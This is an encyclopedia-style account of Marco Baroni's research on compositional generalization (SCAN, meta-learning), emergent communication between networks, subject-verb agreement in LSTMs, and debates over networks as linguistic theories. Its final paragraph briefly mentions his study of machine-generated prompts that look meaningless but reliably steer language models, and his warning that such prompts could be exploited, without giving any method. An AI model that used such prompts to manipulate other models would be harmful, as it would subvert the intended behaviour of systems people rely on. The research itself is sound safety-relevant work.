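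In his summary for ICREA, *Can neural networks learn fast, like children do?*, Baroni writes that the method lets systems such as ChatGPT learn compositionally "just like children", so that a network that knows "twice" immediately understands "to tiktok twice". The more careful *Nature* article calls training on thousands of related grammars implausible as an account of child development, and only proposes applying the method to large language models.

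### Objections to the 2023 study

Lake and Baroni claim in the abstract of their *Nature* article that they successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, and critics have focused on that claim. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) examined the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had set aside for validation. They found that 179 of them use a combination of functions that also occurs in the training set, if one ignores which word has which meaning. The network could therefore have learned those combinations in training and then looked up which word had which meaning. On its three worst languages it answered only 41%, 52% and 54% of the questions correctly, and in one it kept treating a word for "twice" as "thrice".

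Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, kept the examples from the human experiment and changed the final question. They generated 100 new questions and ran each with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 questions correctly every time, 24 only some of the time, and the other 25 never. On one question its accuracy was 62% when the new word meant green and 16% when it meant yellow, though the choice of colour should make no difference.

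Their most damaging result concerns a function that repeats a colour *n* times. The training languages contained only functions with outputs of two to eight circles, and the network could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or just once. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any functions of length four, it could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, although it had seen functions of lengths three and five. People would presumably manage this easily, but Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge that nobody has tested them on it.

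They also argue that good behaviour would not settle the matter. Fodor and Pylyshyn always accepted that a network could behave systematically. They wanted a theory that explains why no one understands "John saw Mary" without also understanding "Mary saw John", and a network that has learned to pass a test does not by itself provide one. This reading of the 1988 argument is right, and it means the *Nature* abstract is too strong. Still, the study showed that a standard network can learn to use a new word systematically within a familiar kind of task if its training prepares it for that kind of task, which the SCAN results had left in doubt.

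In *Compositional-ARC*, Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found the same benefit outside language. They trained a small network on puzzles in which an object's shape, its colour and a neighbouring object each trigger a change, such as a rotation or a shift. Each puzzle showed the changes singly and in pairs, and the network had to apply all three at once. It outperformed OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The small network had an advantage, because it had trained on more than 80,000 such puzzles, while the language models had only the examples they were given in each puzzle.

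### What has changed since 2018

*Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* (2025) lists many methods that now get perfect or nearly perfect scores on SCAN, though they rely on extra training data or on special designs that may not work elsewhere. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes a specialized system that scores 99.59%. In the same experiments, ordinary Transformers trained only on SCAN still failed on longer sequences and new sentence patterns.

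Large language models are trained on a vast amount of text before they are tested on SCAN. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave an OpenAI model 14 worked examples that showed how to break a command into shorter ones. The model then solved at least 99% of the length split, on which every network in the original study had failed. Although the examples supplied the strategy, the model applied it correctly to new commands.

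The invented colour language was harder at first. GPT-4 scored 58% on it, according to Goodale and Mascarenhas. In a New York University press release for the 2023 study, Baroni said language models still struggled with compositional generalization but had improved in recent years.

Neural networks have improved a great deal since the SCAN paper, and its description of systematic generalization as beyond the reach of the best networks is out of date. Planning is a demanding test because a system has to assemble known actions into a new sequence that reaches a goal. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on newly written planning problems, so that they could not have memorized the answers. GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360, more than the 234 solved by the best conventional planning program.

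Small networks trained from scratch can still fail to combine what they learn. In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) trained Transformers to turn one grid of digits into another by shifting rows and columns and rotating blocks. The largest Transformer solved 79.6% of ordinary new puzzles, but 55.3% of a set in which the effects of the moves often cancel or hide one another, and 15.8% of the hardest third. When given all but the last move of each solution, it scored about as well as on ordinary puzzles. Qi and colleagues also point out that SCAN's commands state which actions to take, so a network never has to find a plan.

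Scale and varied training have overcome much of the failure in practice. It is harder to tell what large models have learned, because nobody can easily check which combinations were already in their training text. SCAN had the advantage that Lake and Baroni knew exactly what each network had seen.

### Languages that networks invent

The roadmap had suggested in passing that several Learners might communicate with and teach one another. Emergent communication, the line of work behind ALiEN, gave Baroni a second way to study compositionality, by examining the codes that networks develop.

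*Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016) reports pilot experiments with a simple referential game. One network is given the target object and sends a signal, which the other network uses to pick out the target. Both are rewarded if the choice is right. The networks learned to play successfully, but their signals did not necessarily correspond to meanings that a human language would express.

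Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni developed the game in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016), which appeared at a conference the next year. The sender and receiver see a pair of images, and the sender picks a symbol from a fixed set of symbols that initially have no meaning. The need to coordinate was enough to produce a shared code, but human-like word meanings required further intervention. The researchers changed the game to bring the symbols closer to intuitive categories, and they tied the code to natural language by also teaching the sender to label images. The results are useful for theories of how language began, but they do not show how people acquired their first words, because the networks had a vocabulary and a common goal from the start.

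Such experiments are awkward to program because a network normally learns through many tiny adjustments, but a message made of separate symbols cannot change by a tiny amount. Baroni helped develop *EGG* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019), a toolkit with ready-made components for these games. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) calls it the field's most widely used framework.

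The codes can be very unlike human languages. People tend to have short words for things they mention often. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues found that networks gave the most frequent inputs the longest messages, and that messages in general drifted towards the maximum length. Long messages are easier for the listening network to tell apart, and the speaking network has no penalty for length, whereas people need effort to speak. Because short messages for frequent inputs did not arise when length took no effort, the experiment supports the idea that saving effort helps keep common words short, though it cannot show that effort is the only cause in people.

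The same group then asked whether networks need a compositional code to describe new things. Such a code might use one symbol for an object's colour and another for its shape, so that a receiver could decode "blue triangle" without having encountered one before. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, found that networks learned to communicate about new combinations if their inputs were varied enough. More compositional codes did not improve this ability, but new networks learned them more easily, even networks with a different design.

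This suggests that compositionality could survive in human languages without being necessary for generalization, because each generation has to learn the language and compositional languages may be easier to pass on. In *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020), however, Kharitonov and Baroni wrote small artificial languages by hand and found that networks could learn a non-compositional one as fast as a compositional one, or faster, depending on the task. They suggested that researchers might stop treating compositionality as a goal and aim directly for codes that networks learn quickly and can generalize.

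*Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022) disputes the wider conclusion, arguing that compositionality does matter for generalization when the test data are suitable. The disagreement is partly about measurement, because a network may use a regular code whose parts don't match the properties a researcher chose to measure. The 2020 results show that a code can work without obvious word-like parts, but they do not show that people could use such a language.

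### ALiEN and the "universal" language

With ALiEN, Baroni tried to put this research to practical use. According to CORDIS, the first experiments were to test how the input, the size of the community and the channel affect the codes that emerge. Later experiments were to connect existing networks by adding only light input and output layers. The ultimate aim was a "universal" language for networks with different designs and functions.

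Two of the publications CORDIS lists examine networks that describe images in English. In *Communication breakdown* (2022), Dessì, Baroni and colleagues gave image captions to a network that had to find the matching picture among very similar ones. It did much better with captions written by another network than with those written by people. Human readers who got the network's captions did little better than chance, so the captions looked like English but carried information that only another network could use well.

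The following year, in *Cross-domain image captioning with discriminative finetuning*, the team rewarded a captioning network when a second network could identify the picture from its caption. The captions became plainer and more informative. On one collection of images, they helped people pick out the right picture better than human-written captions did. Training the network to communicate this way improved its use of a human language it had already learned, which is easier to use and inspect than an invented code.

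Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues came closest to the original plan in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (2023). They had several image-processing networks with different designs and training play the referential game as a community. The networks developed a shared code for picking out a target image, and a network from outside the community learned it easily. The code also worked to some extent for categories of objects that had not appeared in training.

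This achieves the proposal's aim of connecting different existing networks, but only within one task and one kind of input. The networks all process images, and they only have to communicate which image is the target. A universal language would also have to work for networks that do other jobs, and express requests or instructions as well as refer to objects. CORDIS lists publications up to 2024, but none is devoted to the planned home automation trial, in which the code would have had to meet some of these requirements.

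## What trained networks can tell linguists

SCAN was a tiny artificial language, but in the same years Baroni was also testing networks on the grammar of real languages. These networks were LSTMs trained only to predict the next word in ordinary text, without any explicit information about what a subject or a verb is. Any grammar they had must have come from the text, the design of the network, or both. Baroni at first emphasized the text and later attributed more to the design.

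### Agreement at a distance

A verb agrees with its subject no matter how many words come between them. In "the girl you met yesterday through her friends thinks", the verb is singular because of *girl*, even though the plural *friends* comes right before it. Linguists use such sentences to check whether a speaker follows the structure of a sentence or only the order of its words.

In 2016 Tal Linzen and colleagues found that networks could handle long-distance agreement if trained on it directly, but that word prediction alone did not seem to be enough. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, including Linzen and Baroni, tested word prediction again in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018). They trained LSTMs on about 80 million words of Wikipedia in each of four languages. They gave each network the start of a sentence and checked whether it assigned a higher probability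 to the correct form of the next word than to the wrong one. The two words that had to agree were separated by at least three others.

A network could pass this test without having learned any grammar. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it might choose *bark* because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. The researchers therefore also replaced the content words with random words of the same grammatical form, so that "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The idea comes from Noam Chomsky, who in 1957 used "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" to show that a sentence can be grammatical without making sense. Chomsky founded generative linguistics, which describes languages by formal rules and holds that people's knowledge of these rules is partly innate.

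| Correct choices | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, real sentences | 92.1% | 81.0% | 94.7% | 96.1% |
| LSTM, nonsense sentences | 85.5% | 74.1% | 80.8% | 88.8% |
| LSTM limited to five-word windows, nonsense sentences | 78.0% | 58.2% | 77.5% | 85.7% |
| Always choosing the more frequent form, nonsense sentences | 54.1% | 42.5% | 63.1% | 54.0% |

Italian speakers who took the same test were right on 94.5% of the real sentences and 88.4% of the nonsense ones, about three points more than the network in each case. People and the network also tended to make mistakes on the same sentences. Given an Italian phrase meaning "truly pedestrian orchard of rules", both wrongly made *pedestrian* agree with *rules*.

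The English scores are the least certain, because they come from only 41 original sentences of two types. Some of the network's English errors were also defensible. For example, *need* could be a noun after "if you have any questions or". In Russian, a network that saw only a few words at a time did nearly as well as the full network, which means that much of the Russian score does not require a long memory. The full network's advantage was far larger in English and Italian.

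Gulordava and colleagues tentatively concluded that the networks had built abstract grammatical representations. They added that the text itself must contain enough information for a system to learn some syntax, even if it has no explicit bias towards syntactic structure.

### Two units out of 1,300

To find out how a network keeps track of the subject, which these scores don't show, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, switched off each of the English network's 1,300 units in turn. Two had an exceptional effect. Without the first, which mattered only for plural subjects, accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car greet the guy" fell from 92% to 48%, which is about chance. Without the second, which mattered only for singular subjects, accuracy on sentences with a plural noun between the subject and the verb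 fell from 87% to 54%.

Each unit of an LSTM has gates that control what enters its memory, how long it stays there and when it affects the output. The two number units store the number of the subject, largely shut out the nouns that follow, and release the stored value at the verb. Another unit registers that a phrase has come between subject and verb, and is strongly connected to the number units. The network therefore used some information about sentence structure. It also had a simpler backup, a group of units that record the number of the most recent noun.

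With so few long-range units, the network should be able to hold only one grammatical number at a time. Baroni gives the example "The kid that the dogs near the toy like is tired". The number units store the singular of *kid* until *is*, so they cannot also store the plural of *dogs*. The network must therefore use the latest noun, *toy*, to predict the first verb, and will wrongly predict *likes* instead of *like*. It should thus fail on *dogs* and *like*, even though *kid* and *is* are farther apart.

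In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested this on an Italian network and on 61 Italian-speaking psychology students. The students read sentences one word at a time and reported any errors. When the two grammatical subjects in a sentence differed in number, the network did worse than chance on the inner verb. The students also made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, as predicted, but stayed slightly above chance.

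A second prediction failed. If people also had only a few units for carrying number, a phrase such as "near the toy" between the inner subject and its verb should have made the inner verb much harder for them, as it did for the network. The effect in people was not statistically significant. Baroni later wrote that the study suggests people may use a similarly sparse mechanism, but he mentioned only the first result. The evidence is weaker than his account suggests. Studying the network led to a surprising and correct prediction about people, but people may make these errors for a different reason.

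### Baroni's case for networks as theories

Few theoretical linguists paid attention to this research. Baroni tried to measure the neglect in *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2022), a chapter he first posted in 2021. Of the 514 citations Google Scholar listed for Linzen's 2016 article, he counted six from theoretical linguistics, even on a broad definition of the field, and four from computational agriculture. Three of the six were opinion pieces, one of them by Linzen himself. Baroni then collected 37 recent papers from LingBuzz, an archive of linguistics preprints, and found that none mentioned deep learning, though they often cited work from other fields, including neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour.

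He put much of the blame on the researchers who analyse networks, because they had not made clear what their results meant for linguistics. When they did discuss theory, they usually turned to an old dispute about innateness. Many generative linguists argue that children hear too little language to work out its grammar unaided, so they must be born with some grammatical knowledge. A network that starts as a blank slate and still learns the grammar would count against this argument.

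Baroni replied that modern networks are not blank slates. His main evidence is an experiment by Eugene Kharitonov and Rahma Chaabouni, who trained networks on just four examples:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| aabaa | b |
| bbabb | a |
| aaaaa | a |
| bbbbb | b |

Two rules fit these examples equally well, one that outputs the middle letter and one that outputs the third. They give different outputs for a longer string such as *aaabaaa*, where the middle letter is *b* and the third is *a*. Transformers and LSTMs with attention were strongly biased toward the middle letter, while convolutional networks and LSTMs without attention were strongly biased toward the third. All of them were trained on the same data, so the difference must come from their designs.

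In 2019 Lakretz, Baroni and colleagues described LSTMs as lacking significant linguistic priors, meaning built-in assumptions about language. But by 2021 Baroni thought such networks had substantial priors that nobody had chosen for linguistic reasons.

Baroni proposed treating neural networks as linguistic theories. In his view, the architecture of an untrained network is a general theory, because it determines which grammars a learner can acquire and which it acquires most easily. Once trained on Italian, the network is a grammar of Italian, because it can predict which sentences a speaker would accept. This resembles the distinction in generative linguistics between what a child is born with and what an adult knows.

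Baroni named two obstacles. The first is that researchers have little commitment to any particular design. At a 2018 workshop on analysing networks, 12 of the 13 relevant papers studied LSTMs. Two years later, all nine relevant papers studied Transformers, and none gave a linguistic reason for the change. Researchers had switched because Transformers worked better in applications, although a Transformer takes in a whole passage at once, which makes it a less plausible model of a human reader. If an LSTM and a Transformer are different theories, linguists can't be expected to accept evidence about one as evidence about the other.

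The second obstacle is that researchers seldom know how a network produces its answers. They mostly check whether it has learned patterns that linguists already know, whereas a good theory also predicts new ones. The work on number units did both, but it took about four years, and by then many engineers considered the LSTM obsolete. Baroni wanted more studies at that pace.

Baroni did not expect networks to replace symbolic grammars. He thought symbolic grammars better explained recursion, the nesting of structures inside one another, while networks better explained the less regular parts of language, such as words with several related meanings or suffixes that attach only to some words. He had studied such cases with distributional semantics. On this view, researchers had spent too much effort on agreement, which symbolic grammars already handle well.

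### The objections

The most direct reply came within days of the preprint. Dingemanse (2021), in *Linguistic roots of connectionism*, liked the proposal but objected that Baroni nearly always equated linguistic theory with Chomsky's. Baroni had written that ideas from theoretical linguistics played no role in the recent progress of language technology. Dingemanse pointed to Jeffrey Elman's 1991 work on recurrent networks, which cites linguists of many schools. This shows that the two fields were once closer, though it doesn't refute a claim about recent engineering. Dingemanse's other example is more damaging, because Baroni ended by wondering whether networks might inspire a theory of language based on storage and retrieval, and linguists outside the Chomskyan tradition had been working on such theories for years.

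The philosopher Dupre (2021) raises a more fundamental objection in *(What) Can Deep Learning Contribute to Theoretical Linguistics?*, without discussing Baroni's chapter. Generative linguists separate competence, the system of rules in a speaker's mind, from performance, what the speaker says. A network learns from performance. Dupre argues that performance can differ from competence by much more than random slips. If slips were the only difference, a network could filter them out and recover the rules.

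People may learn "Saw Marcel at the shops earlier" as an exception that their grammar doesn't generate. Parts of the grammar may also leave no audible trace. For example, many generative linguists posit a second, silent copy of *the team* after *bought* in "The team that the millionaire bought lost". A network can learn to produce such sentences in some simpler way, and the difference wouldn't matter for engineering. A child also hears only performance, but generative linguists hold that innate knowledge guides the child to the right rules.

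This is a serious problem for Baroni's claim that a trained network is a grammar, if mainstream generative theory is right about how far competence is removed from speech. Dupre says his conclusion depends on that condition, which he acknowledges many linguists reject. He also accepts that networks could help show how much of a grammar children can learn from what they hear. His argument hardly affects the study of nested clauses, because that study concerned the errors people make, which are part of performance. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) is more hopeful, even about competence, and argues that models trained under plausible conditions and tested with careful controls can help evaluate linguistic hypotheses.

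The dispute grew in 2023, when the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued that language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. He cited Baroni to support the idea that the models are theories. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, a reply by Kodner, Payne and Heinz, pointed out that Piantadosi had left out the other half of Baroni's claim, which is that networks are not blank slates. If a network learns well because of its built-in preferences, its success does not show that learners can learn without them.

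Critics also object that large models need far more text than children do. Children hear at most about ten million words a year, while GPT-3 trained on 300 billion word pieces. The objection is weaker against the agreement studies, whose networks learned from about as many words as a child would hear in eight years at that rate, though from an encyclopedia instead of conversation.

Kodner and colleagues also reject the other half of Baroni's claim. They argue that a network isn't a theory, because it predicts without explaining. Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy at first predicted the planets' movements better than Copernicus's did, but it was wrong about why they moved. Baroni had partly anticipated this objection by naming the lack of understanding of how networks work as an obstacle. His best example supports his critics on one point, because the explanation for the agreement errors came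 from the researchers. They had to analyse the network's internal workings to arrive at their account of two number units and a backup. It seems more accurate to call a network a possible source of a theory than a theory itself.

Baroni's claim about untrained designs has been better received, even among generative linguists. Chesi, who works within Chomsky's current framework, says in *A conclusive remark on linguistic theorizing and language modeling* (2025) that critics often attack trained models when they should be examining the designs. No generative linguist would confuse an adult's grammar with the innate capacity for learning it. Some critics object that networks can in principle compute almost anything and so rule nothing out. Chesi answers that unrestricted grammar rules have the same power, and that much of Chomsky's early work was a search for suitable restrictions. He calls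 Baroni's position on this point "entirely reasonable".

Chesi's team tried to build a linguistic idea into a small network by changing its gates so that it combined words more as a grammar does. The network barely reached the baseline on a standard grammar test. But it was consistent within a given type of sentence, choosing the same side, right or wrong, more than 80% of the time.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

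Linguists no longer ignore language models. Chesi was closing a special issue on the subject, and an article by Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* drew replies from linguists, psychologists, philosophers and others. They still disagree sharply. One group of critics calls the models useless for linguistics. Lupyan (2025) replies in *Large language models have learned to use language* that it is unscientific to judge a model by how well it fits one particular theory.

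*Not-So-Strange Love* (McCoy 2026) gives the clearest example of a network that starts out with a linguistic theory. McCoy's team used meta-learning, the method Lake and Baroni had applied to invented languages, to give a network the preferences of a generative theory of syllables. The network then learned new syllable patterns from 100 examples, while ordinary networks needed 20,000. It could also learn patterns that the theory rules out, but only with far more data, so the theory's strict ban had become a strong preference in the network. Baroni had described existing network designs as theories that nobody had written down, and McCoy showed that researchers can also start from a written theory and build it into a network.

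Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, accept that models could work this way. They say models do not replace linguistic theories, but they consider the models' success better news for the distributional tradition, which critics had long thought incapable of handling complex structure. They mention "Frege in Space", a 2014 article in which Baroni and his colleagues set out the programme behind COMPOSES. Such hand-built systems did not scale up, but Futrell and Mahowald think language models may have learned something similar on their own, though nobody has yet shown this.

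### Inside large language models

Much of Baroni's recent work addresses his second obstacle, but in models far too large for anyone to understand one unit at a time. A Transformer processes text in a series of layers. Each layer represents the text as thousands of numbers, the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The points for different texts need not fill that space. A curled sheet of paper, for example, takes up three dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is two, because the distances along and across the sheet are enough to locate any spot on it. The intrinsic dimension of a layer's points indicates in how many independent ways the model's representations vary there.

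In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) measured the intrinsic dimension of representations in five language models on three collections of text. They found that every model had a distinct phase of processing in which this dimension was high. The representations in this phase are the first that researchers can successfully reuse for other language tasks, and those of one model can be used to predict those of another. Cheng and colleagues interpret the phase as the point where a model first forms a full abstract representation of its input. Models that reached it earlier were better at predicting text.

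The agreement between models helps with Baroni's first obstacle, because a result that holds for five models is less likely to become obsolete when one of them does. All five are Transformers, however, so the result may not apply to other designs. The method also gives a coarser explanation than the number units did, since it shows roughly where a model processes language but not which rule it applies there.

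Two papers from 2025 examine the last step, where a model chooses the next word. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, by Iuri Macocco, Baroni and colleagues, concerns a few coordinates in the last layer that take extreme values for most inputs. They raise the probability of common words, which is a good guess when little else is known, but the other coordinates can outweigh them when the context calls for a rarer word. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs*, by Beatrix Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, concerns words that are among the likely continuations of an unusually large number of texts. These are also mostly common words that suit their contexts, so they don't harm prediction. But misleading hubs can appear when researchers compare a model's representations by cosine, the usual measure in distributional semantics.

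Baroni and his colleagues have also studied machine-generated prompts, strings that look meaningless to people but have predictable effects on a language model, and have warned that others could exploit this weakness to cause harm. In the 2021 chapter, Baroni wrote that analysing networks has practical as well as linguistic value, because engineers need to understand how a system behaves before they can improve it, and that this understanding is also important for AI safety.
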